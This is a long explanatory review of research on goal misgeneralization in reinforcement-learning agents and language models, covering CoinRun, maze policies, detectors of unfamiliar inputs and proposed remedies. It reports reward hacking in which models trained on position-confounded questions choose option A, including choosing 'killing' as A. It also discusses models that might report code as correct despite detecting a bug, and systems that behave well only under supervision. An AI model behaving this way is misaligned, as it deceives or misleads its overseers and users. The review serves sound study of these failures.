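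These conditions hold for almost any realistic task, but they don't guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy. In the 2 percent experiment, running right still almost always led to the coin in training and still didn't reliably lead to it in the test, yet the agents mostly learned to go for the coin. The outcome depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that use simpler features, as "move right" does, or that give feedback more often, as collecting keys does.

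Later work on the colour maze suggests that these biases are hard to describe in human terms. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They found that the original game shrinks the picture before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

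Next they replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents chose the line. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents learn to spot the yellow line through a particular grid, and that the choice of grid is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the red grid can find a yellow gem but will have trouble seeing a green line. It would have been reasonable to conclude from the 89 percent result that the agents follow colour, but that conclusion would have been a poor guide to how they responded to the green line.

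The 100 agents in each of these comparisons were trained the same way and differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it practises on. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line in another experiment, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it was as good at mazes as the others. Researchers who tested only a few agents would probably have missed it.

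Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. They used different objects and mazes, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that neither preference is a general law. They also trained each agent with only one seed, which is a real weakness because the seed can affect an agent's preference.

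The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

An object that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being chosen over it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. An agent trained with one goal at a time therefore has something like a ranking of objects it was never trained to compare.

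Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then on another, and the first often left a trace. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and letting training raise the values of the goal's features until they add up to a target. In the simplest version, with a target of 1 and all features equally easy to learn, the values w change to

w + ((1 − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²) φ

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the rest. Start from zero and train on a red cross, and "red" and "cross" each get 0.5. Now train on a red ring. "Red" already supplies 0.5, so "red" and "ring" share the missing 0.5 and end up at 0.75 and 0.25. A red ring is then worth 1 and a red cross 1.25, so the model predicts that the agent will still prefer the cross, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

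The full model predicted choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. But a version that ignored training order did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

### Why this is a covariate shift

In the engineers' classification, the moved coin is a covariate shift. The input x is the screen and the correct answer y is the best move. Screens with a coin in the middle of the level never occurred in training but are common in the test, so q(x) ≠ p(x). The coin is worth 10 wherever it lies, so the best move for any screen doesn't change, and q(y|x) = p(y|x). The keys and chests are a clearer case, because the researchers changed only how common each object was.

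The colour maze fits the definition of covariate shift less well. No training screen contained a red line or a yellow gem, so the correct answer for such a screen depends entirely on what the designers intended. The change is a covariate shift if they had always wanted the agent to seek the line, whatever its colour.

Moving the coin is a covariate shift, but, as with the delivery robot, knowing this isn't enough to predict how the agent will fail. Making the screen too dark to show the pits would also be a covariate shift, but the agent would fall in. Hodge and colleagues' division into sensory and semantic shifts isn't enough to predict the failure either. Moving the coin is a sensory shift, and making the end wall permeable is a semantic one because it changes how the game responds to an action, yet the agent ran competently to the right in both tests.

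The York diagram does suggest collecting more data with the coin in the middle of a level, and the 2 percent result shows that this repair works. But an engineer first needs some sign that something is wrong, and researchers have since tested whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs provide one in CoinRun.

### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the internals of one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

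Mini and colleagues first ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor description of this particular network. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall seems to attract the mouse more than cheese that is equally far to walk but further away on the screen. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

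About halfway through its layers, the network has turned the picture into 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the 11 grids with those from another maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 percent of 200 cases. If the cheese was in different places, the move changed in 40 percent.

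They could also steer the mouse by changing just one of 32,768 numbers. When they set one value in one of the 11 grids to 5.5, the mouse often walked to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 grids, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

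Mini and colleagues also recorded how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations. Subtracting that change made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to do so. They made a similar record for the corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. They had partial control of the network without a full explanation of how it works.

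The mouse passes by cheese that its network has located correctly. This matters to a safety engineer because better vision would not help much, and a test of the vision alone would find little wrong. The same may not be true of every misgeneralizing agent. During this network's training, the cheese moved around within its region, so keeping track of it was useful. A mouse whose cheese was always in exactly the same square might never have learned to locate it.

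### Decision trees with a readable rule

Engineers could avoid much of this investigation if they could read the policy directly. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) use PPO to train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then build a tree that imitates it, but the tree often performs much worse and doesn't quite match what the network does. The trees that Marton and colleagues train directly have about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to read.

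They tested the method on DistShift, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal in the top right corner without stepping into lava. The goal and the lava stayed in place during training, and the tree solved the game. The tree's questions showed that the agent kept an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and did not step into lava directly in front of it. Nothing in the tree dealt with finding the goal or getting round the lava, so the researchers could see the problem before they moved anything.

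When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They present this as goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like capability misgeneralization, since the agent did not competently reach anything. Its policy was also a short rule that depended only on the neighbouring squares, which is almost exactly what Langosco and colleagues mean by a device. The case is better evidence that a readable policy can reveal a shortcut than that the shortcut was a goal. After further training with the goal and lava at random positions, a new decision tree solved the varied game and included tests for recognising the goal.

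This probably would not work for CoinRun. The DistShift tree tests the contents of the nine squares in the agent's view, and each has an obvious meaning, such as wall or lava. CoinRun agents receive an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which is 12,288 numbers. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, lists images among the inputs that tree-based models handle poorly. Even if a tree could play the game, an engineer would learn very little from a test of one pixel's brightness about whether the agent was looking for the coin.

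## Goal misgeneralization in language models, and the dispute over what counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives rewards. Language models do much of their learning without rewards, by predicting the next word of a text. In 2022, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind therefore proposed a definition that covers any learning system and included a language model among their examples. Researchers still disagree about whether such a model has a goal in any useful sense, and whether the idea of goal misgeneralization adds much to what engineers already knew about misleading correlations.

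### A definition for any learner

Shah and colleagues call a system capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording the system's prompt or training it on a few more examples. The system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

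Langosco and colleagues did not require the system to be capable of the intended goal, and adding that requirement makes some cases harder to classify. The maze mouse that Mini and colleagues examined had located the cheese it walked past, so it would probably need little tuning to go there. If a mouse had never learned to recognise cheese, its failure might count as a capability failure. The classification depends on how much tuning counts as quick, and Shah and colleagues describe their definition of capability as provisional.

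They also give an example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices by giving each flight the score

θ₁ × price + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × (1 if it flies at night, otherwise 0)

and booking the flight with the highest score. The customer, Alice, dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and her true weights are (−1, −5, −3). In one past choice she took a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over one-stop flights priced at 4 and 8. In another she took a non-stop night flight at 8 over one-stop flights at 5 and 7. The weights (1, −5, 2) explain both choices perfectly, because each time she took the only non-stop flight.

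The assistant now has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice's weights score them −4 and −12, but the learned weights score them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the more expensive night flight. It learned from correct examples and compares flights without error, but it maximises the wrong objective.

### The harmful guide and the needless question

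In the best-known example from Shah and colleagues, an agent followed a harmful guide from sphere to sphere while its penalties mounted. Other researchers had trained the agent to learn the correct order by watching a partner that knew it, not to produce this failure. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order and finish alone. It was rewarded only for its own visits, not for following. However, training also had it predict the partner's position, which may have made "follow the partner" easy to learn.

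In the test, the partner stayed throughout and was wrong for the first time. Until then, the intended goal and the proxy goal had required nearly the same route. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow.

The language model was Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues put ten sample dialogues in its prompt, without training it further. In each dialogue, a user asks the computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

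Gopher coped with expressions that had one or three unknown variables. When there were none, it tended to ask a question anyway, although the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8. Because Gopher could do the sum, Shah and colleagues attribute to it the different goal of asking the user at least one question before answering.

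Calling this a "goal" is generous, since Gopher may simply have continued a pattern in which the computer's first line was always a question. The researchers also chose examples that would produce the failure, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

They considered one language model that nobody had built to demonstrate the failure. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If the training questions were mostly innocent, a model that learned to "give an informative answer" would have received the same approval as one that learned to "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of the shoplifting advice. The example would then be specification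 gaming, in which a system does well by a flawed measure, because the feedback itself was wrong. Without knowing what the raters would have preferred, outsiders can't tell whether this was specification gaming or goal misgeneralization.

### Shortcuts, snow and a brake light

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes switched places, it classified them by position instead of shape.

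The blue-door robot and the CoinRun agent have both learned shortcuts in this sense. Shah and colleagues accept the connection between shortcuts and goal misgeneralization, which they describe as a subset of generalization failures. They suggest that a classifier that labels any dog in the snow a wolf can be seen as having the goal of detecting snow. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies shortcut learning as a failure of capability. Researchers who agree about what the snow detector does can therefore still disagree about whether its failure is one of goals or of capability.

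The clearest difference between an agent and a classifier is that an agent's action changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier is finished once it gives a label. Researchers can block the maze mouse's route to the corner and see whether it finds another. If it does, they can predict more from "it is going to the corner" than from any list of its moves. A single label allows no comparable test, and calling the snow detector's shortcut a goal adds little.

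*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example that is harder to classify. A network learns to drive by imitating recordings of a person driving. The camera's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's behaviour very well. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard had been covered in the recordings, the network would have had to learn when to brake from the road.

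The car is an illustration, but the researchers produced the same kind of failure in simulated control tasks and Atari games by showing the imitator its previous action. The network learns the brake-light rule, just as the robot learns the blue-door rule, because two rules fit the training data and the wrong one is easier to learn. However, the car's failure looks like incompetence. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the system does almost perfectly, and a car that fails to brake isn't doing anything skilfully. Ambiguous training data can therefore lead to incompetence or goal misgeneralization, depending on whether the easier rule produces competent behaviour.

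### Better planning towards the wrong goal

The distinction between the two failures matters most when repairing them. Ngo and colleagues argue that better planning can make a wrong goal more harmful, and they have in mind agents such as PlaNet. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, uses a learned transition model to predict where each would lead, and refines its plan towards the sequences that a learned reward model rates highest.

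Suppose the delivery robot plans like this in the second building, its reward model gives 1 for any blue door, and every blue door it can reach belongs to the wrong tenant. A correct delivery is worth +1 to the company, a wrong one −1 and a returned parcel 0. With a poor transition model, the robot reaches its chosen door on 60 percent of trips, and the average result is −0.6. If engineers improve the transition model so that the robot reaches the door on 95 percent of trips, the average falls to −0.95. With a correct reward model, the same improvement would have raised the average from +0.6 to +0.95.

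This is a good reason not to treat every failure after a shift as a lack of skill. But it relies on being able to improve the transition model while the reward model stays wrong, and many agents don't have these as separate parts. Ngo and colleagues offer planning agents as a source of intuition and leave open how far a single network can plan towards goals implicitly. They also use a stricter notion of an internally represented goal. A policy has one only if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome, and Gopher's needless question gives no evidence that Gopher does this.

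### A definition without goals

Alignment can be defined without reference to goals. Nobody can observe a system's "true" goal directly, and it may not have a coherent one, whereas its behaviour is what harms people. On this view, a system is aligned in a given situation if it behaves there as its designers intended, and researchers should ask whether that behaviour carries over to other situations. This approach covers even a system that behaves well only under supervision, because the end of supervision is itself a distributional shift.

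Researchers can test this framing without first settling what goes on inside a network. It also connects the work of engineers and alignment researchers, since both can study how behaviour changes with the situation. Shah and colleagues already come close to this framing, because they attribute goals only on the basis of behaviour.

However, a goal can be a useful summary of behaviour. Engineers who know that the robot heads for blue doors can work out where the parcels will end up in a third building. They can predict little about that building if they know only that the robot's good behaviour failed to carry over to the second. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' choices are useful in the same way.

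A description of an agent's goal can be approximate. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples, but it did so less single-mindedly than an agent whose only goal was to collect shields would have. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the most extreme proxy goal, and there may be no more precise way to say what its goal was.

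### Language models trained on a misleading cue

Gopher is an example of goal misgeneralization outside video games under Shah and colleagues' definition, though a weak one, because its "training" consisted of ten dialogues in a prompt. The closest counterpart to CoinRun came in August 2026, in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, for which Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar trained language models on school mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A.

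The experiment used 1,266 problems, turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. The training method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average for those attempts. A model earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. In a comparison group, the correct option was in a random position. The test used 135 new questions, also with the correct option in a random position.

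Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, got about 67 percent right after ordinary training. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. Some larger Qwen models largely ignored the position cue and stayed accurate.

The models' written reasoning shows that this is more than a loss of skill. In one answer, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one carton of juice cost 2 dollars more than another, but chose option A when the correct answer was D. A strict check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this pattern in 29 percent of the 1.5B model's answers and 19 percent of the 3B model's. When a second language model judged the answers, the figures were 43 and 66 percent. The two results differ widely for the 3B model, but both were close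 to zero after that model had ordinary training.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the rate at which the 1.5B model chose A rose from 27 to 77 percent. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the model chose killing in 84 percent of 50 attempts when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by letter rather than content. After 200 further training steps with random positions, it still chose killing 70 percent of the time when that was option A.

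Mishra and colleagues write that solving a problem and always choosing A earn identical reward in training. This is exactly true only for a model that never makes a mistake. A model that solves 67 percent of the problems can earn the remaining third of the reward by switching to A, and GRPO will push it to do so. A nearly perfect model has little to gain from switching, which may help explain why the larger Qwen models resisted. It can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1-8B was fairly good at the problems and still collapsed. But it suggests a limit to the argument about planning. Extra skill is harmful once a system has the wrong goal, but earlier skill may make the system less likely to learn that goal.

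Mishra and colleagues call their result goal misgeneralization. It passes Shah and colleagues' test of capability unusually well, because the model's own reasoning often contains the correct number. The evidence that the model learned a goal is weaker. "Always choose A" is a fixed response that takes no skill, and Langosco and colleagues would probably class it as a device. The confound was also as strong as possible. If a retained capability and a learned proxy are enough for goal misgeneralization, the claim about video games is out of date, but this experiment doesn't show a language model overcoming varied obstacles to reach an unintended goal.

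Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in the behaviour they wanted to study by training a small language model on a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answers questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", while "Bob" does the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, and accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40 percent to zero.

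They explain this with a simple model. If character i has the share w_i = e^{η_i} / Σ_j e^{η_j} of the model's answers and earns an average reward r_i in training, following the gradient of the reward gives

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all characters. With equal shares and rewards of 0.6 for Alice and 0 for Bob, r̄ is 0.3, so η rises at a rate of 0.15 for Alice and falls at the same rate for Bob. What either would do with questions marked B does not enter the equation. The experiment is weak evidence that such failures arise naturally, since the researchers built in both characters, but it shows clearly how training can choose between ready-made policies without changing what the model is able to do.

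Other language-model results are related but fit the definition less well. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models towards one trait at a time and measured 23 others. Training for cooperation also made three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 on a standardised scale. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of such side effects correlated at about 0.35 with the results, whereas the results of the same training on other models correlated at 0.71. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. They don't identify a proxy goal that the training rewarded, so it is hard to say that a goal, rather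 than a temperament, has misgeneralized.

### Two lists of remedies

Surveys classify goal misgeneralization differently. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023, since revised) places it, much as an engineer might, under "learning under distribution shift", emphasising the change in situation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, treats it together with specification gaming, emphasising instead the pursuit of something unintended.

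Ji and colleagues discuss goal misgeneralization alongside shifts that a system causes itself. Shah and colleagues describe an example of both. An agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared almost the whole forest and received next to no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. The agent's own skill caused the shift, without anyone moving it to a new setting.

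The remedies that Ji and colleagues list act during training. Some are algorithms that search for rules that hold across several training distributions. Given data from two buildings whose doors had different colours, such an algorithm could detect that colour is unreliable, but data from one building would give it nothing to compare. Other remedies change the data, for instance by adding adversarial examples. Engineers would recognise most of these remedies from the robustness methods that Mohseni and colleagues review. None of them corresponds to the engineers' run-time alarm and fallback.

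Shah and colleagues suggest something closer to an alarm, which is to keep many of the functions that fit the training data and ask a person when the functions disagree. An ensemble containing one name-reading robot and one blue-door robot would call a porter as soon as it reached the dentist's door. This works only if the ensemble contains both rules. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one agent with a markedly unusual preference among 512, and if that rate held, an ensemble of five would include such an agent about one time in 100. Requiring all the functions to agree may also make the system ask for help constantly.

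They also recommend looking inside a model to select for good reasons as well as good outputs, whereas the engineering surveys mostly use such inspection for other purposes. For language models, developers can instead reward each step of the written reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where each step is easy to check, and does not show that the method would expose an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

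Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose replacing the single training objective with many requirements. Their example is a car that imitates human drivers. Suppose model A's error is 0.02 lower than model B's on ordinary roads, but 0.7 higher at hazards, which make up one frame in 10,000. Model A has the better average and the worse response to danger. Each requirement in their scheme therefore has its own error measure ℓ, its own distribution of situations D and its own limit τ, and the aim is to find a model h that minimises

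Pr[ E_{x∼D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

the probability of failing a requirement drawn at random. Doing better on wide roads can't then make up for hitting someone. Developers also hold back some requirements to see whether success extends to those the model was not trained on.

That would be a good test of the delivery robot if someone had written a requirement about doors of other colours. It could also take a lot of writing, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simpler method needs 3,506 fresh requirements to estimate the gap between training and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture what people want remains unsolved.

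### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem so that they can prove things about it. Let U be the training objective, Ũ a different objective and S the set of training distributions. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if both have the same best policies throughout training:

argmax_π E_σ^π[U] = argmax_π E_σ^π[Ũ] for every σ in S

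They call this goal-environment ambiguity. In the delivery robot example, U is 1 when the robot reaches the named tenant, and Ũ is 1 when it reaches a blue door. The same policies are best for both in the training building.

In their terms, an agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for U in training but, on new distributions, is optimal for Ũ and does very badly by U. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between U and an objective that diverges substantially from it, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then the method may produce one that misgeneralizes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the proof is useful because it shows which assumptions the result depends on. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the policies that fit than others, and real agents are rarely optimal. The definition also sets no limit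 on how contrived Ũ may be, a weakness it shares with Armstrong and colleagues' definition.

Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in honesty. Suppose an engineer trains a language model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and labels every training example accurately. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" then give the same answers on the training examples. They give different answers when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model following the second rule would call that code correct even if it had detected the bug. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the engineer can't label the ones that would distinguish the two rules.

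If the engineer's labels contain mistakes that a model can learn to predict, any agent that is optimal for those labels will reproduce those mistakes. This is a fault in the feedback, like the possible one with InstructGPT. The impossibility theorem covers feedback that is perfect in training. It states that if the engineer would err on some distribution outside training, no method that is indifferent between equally capable agents is guaranteed to produce an honest one.

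The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use more than an agent's answers, such as evidence from inside the network or a known bias towards the honest rule. It also doesn't establish how often training produces a model that imitates the engineer. Finding that out takes experiments like the one with option A.

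## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs tested on an agent with the wrong goal

A safety engineer who expected trouble in CoinRun would probably give the agent a detector of unfamiliar inputs and a way to ask a person for help. The training levels don't show whether the goal is the coin or the far wall, but a person who knows the goal can help if the agent asks in time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They believe they were the first to study asking for help as a way to mitigate goal misgeneralization.

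### An agent that can ask an expert

The researchers used PPO to train a weak agent on the ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that time step, and then the weak agent resumed control.

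Helping the agent takes a supervisor's time, but this burden varies so much between applications that the researchers deducted no reward for it. They varied the threshold for requesting help and recorded the average reward and the share of time steps on which the agent asked. One detector is better than another if the agent earns more reward with it while asking for help equally often.

Five scores came from the weak agent's own choice of action. At each step, the agent draws an action at random, using probabilities that its network calculates from raw scores. Depending on the score used, it asked for help when the highest probability, the highest raw score, the probability of the drawn action or the raw score of that action was low, or when the entropy of the probabilities was high. If the probabilities are 0.7 for running right, 0.2 for jumping and 0.1 for waiting, the highest probability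 is 0.7 whichever action the agent draws, but the probability of the drawn action is 0.2 if it jumps. If all the raw scores fall by 5, the probabilities stay the same, so the change can be detected only from the raw scores.

To set the thresholds, the researchers recorded each score on the ordinary levels and took percentiles. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of the agent's highest probability would make it ask for help on 20 percent of steps in those levels. With that threshold, it asked on very nearly 20 percent of steps in the test, and other percentiles matched about as closely. This is a bad sign, because the agent should have asked more often than the percentile implied if the moved coins had made it less sure of its actions overall.

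### Alarms at the far wall

All five scores led to better results than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none did significantly better than the others. But the researchers examined the runs and found that the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

One interpretation they offer is that the agent realises the level isn't ending with a reward as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had almost no practice at standing against the wall while the game went on, because in training the level ended when it took the coin next to the wall. Its action probabilities there could be uncertain even if it had no expectation about coins.

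Until then, the agent had little reason to be uncertain, because it was good at getting to the wall. The same kind of score does work for some other purposes. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, one of Trinh's co-authors, describes tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its most likely answer helped to predict whether that answer was correct, even for chat models whose probabilities don't match how often they are right. A low probability in those tests indicates difficulty with the intended task, whereas in CoinRun it indicates difficulty with getting to the wall.

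Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unfamiliar screens instead of uncertain actions. They used Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from a centre, and trained it on what the weak agent had encountered in the ordinary levels. One version received the raw picture, and another received the agent's features, which are the numbers in the next-to-last layer of its network. The researchers expected both versions to give a high score as soon as a coin appeared in the middle of a level.

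The version with features clearly beat the action-based scores, but the version with raw pictures barely did. The researchers suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A hypothetical coin of 5 by 5 pixels would cover 0.6 percent of a 64 by 64 picture. SMIRK's team solved a similar problem by cropping the image around the object, but doing the same here would require already knowing that the coin matters.

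### Asking at random

The most informative comparison was with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It significantly outperformed agents that used the five action-based scores to choose when to ask, and did about as well as those that used the two Deep SVDD detectors. The improvement over no help therefore mostly shows that an expert is useful, rather than that detection works.

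Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert often acts before the agent has passed the coin. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to approach and pass a coin, and asks with a probability of 5 percent at each step. The chance that the expert acts at least once during those steps is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

A detector could use up the same number of requests at the wall and never call the expert near the coin. Help at the wall may also be less useful, because the expert controls only one step at a time. The expert can send the agent back to the left, but once the alarm stops, the agent will probably run right again.

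The Deep SVDD detector that used the agent's features also made requests throughout the level. The researchers found no correlation between those requests and a coin in the middle, so the detector may have done well for the same reason that random asking did.

### What the agent's features leave out

To see how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies on the test levels. These policies only decide, at each step, whether the weak agent or the expert acts. One received the picture, and the other received the weak agent's features. Engineers normally can't train on the conditions of use, so the researchers present these policies as a theoretical benchmark. Both did far better than any of the detectors and also outperformed the expert playing alone, so the expert was evidently not perfect, and the weak agent was presumably better at some parts of the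 levels.

The policy given the picture asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given the weak agent's features asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to choose between jumping and walking on. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so it could do well without any information about the coin. It had in effect learned its own proxy, and its advantage would probably shrink if the coins were mostly on flat ground.

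The researchers conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no detector that works from those features can respond to the coin. Li and colleagues raised the same objection to detectors built on a classifier's features. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always next to the wall, so the agent could earn its reward by tracking only one of them.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. PPO could have settled on ledges even if the features contained some information about the coin, as it settled on the wall when it trained the weak agent from pictures that showed the coin. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. Earlier layers may also contain more information about the coin, as the middle of the maze mouse's network did about the cheese, though that mouse had trained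 with cheese in varying places. And the coin may have slightly attracted the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, in which case its network retained at least a faint trace of it.

### A shift that is easy to detect

Detection is much easier for some other shifts. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) used an agent that controls a simulated two-legged walker from camera images and made the walker's torso three to eight times as heavy. A separate network converted short stretches of video into features, and a detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between these features and familiar ones. With a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar stretches, the detector caught more than 95 percent of those with a heavier torso, including at weights Zhao had not used to set it up. The AUROC was at least 0.99.

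A heavier torso doesn't look different, so the detector has to identify the change from how the walker moves. With a torso three or five times as heavy, the walker moves very badly and scores about 26 points, compared with 935 when Zhao lowered the friction instead. A related rule that used the same features classified about 99 percent of the low-friction stretches as familiar. The features therefore seem to respond more to bad walking than to changed physics. This is useful in an alarm because harmless changes don't set it off, but it would not help much in CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps as skilfully as ever while it misses the coin.

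Zhao mainly argues that an alarm does not specify a better action. Retraining the controller on the heavier walkers reduced its score on the normal one by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. The best method added a small network for each kind of shift to correct the controller's actions. When the walker was three or five times its normal weight, this method raised the score by 5 to 8 points, a statistically reliable gain that still left the walker barely able to walk. In CoinRun, by contrast, anyone who knows the goal can say what the agent should do, but the alarm usually comes after the agent has passed the coin.

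### A simple timing rule

Plaut also describes a follow-up to the CoinRun study, by Czempin and colleagues. It was under submission in early 2026 and does not appear to have been published since, so outsiders have only a summary to go on. Once the agent asks for help, the expert now plays the rest of the level. The random baseline decides at the start of each level, with probability p, whether to hand over. If the unaided agent averages N points and the expert averages E, random asking earns

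(1 − p)N + pE

and a detector is useful only if it earns more than this for the same amount of help.

Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD did so. The two best methods were simpler. In one, the agent calls the expert when its highest action probability is low. In the other, it calls the expert with a small fixed probability at every step, whatever is on the screen. The fixed-probability rule works because levels that go wrong last longer. With a probability of 0.5 percent per step, an agent that happens to collect the coin after 50 steps has a 22 percent chance of having called the expert by then, while one still stuck at the wall after 500 steps has a 92 percent chance.

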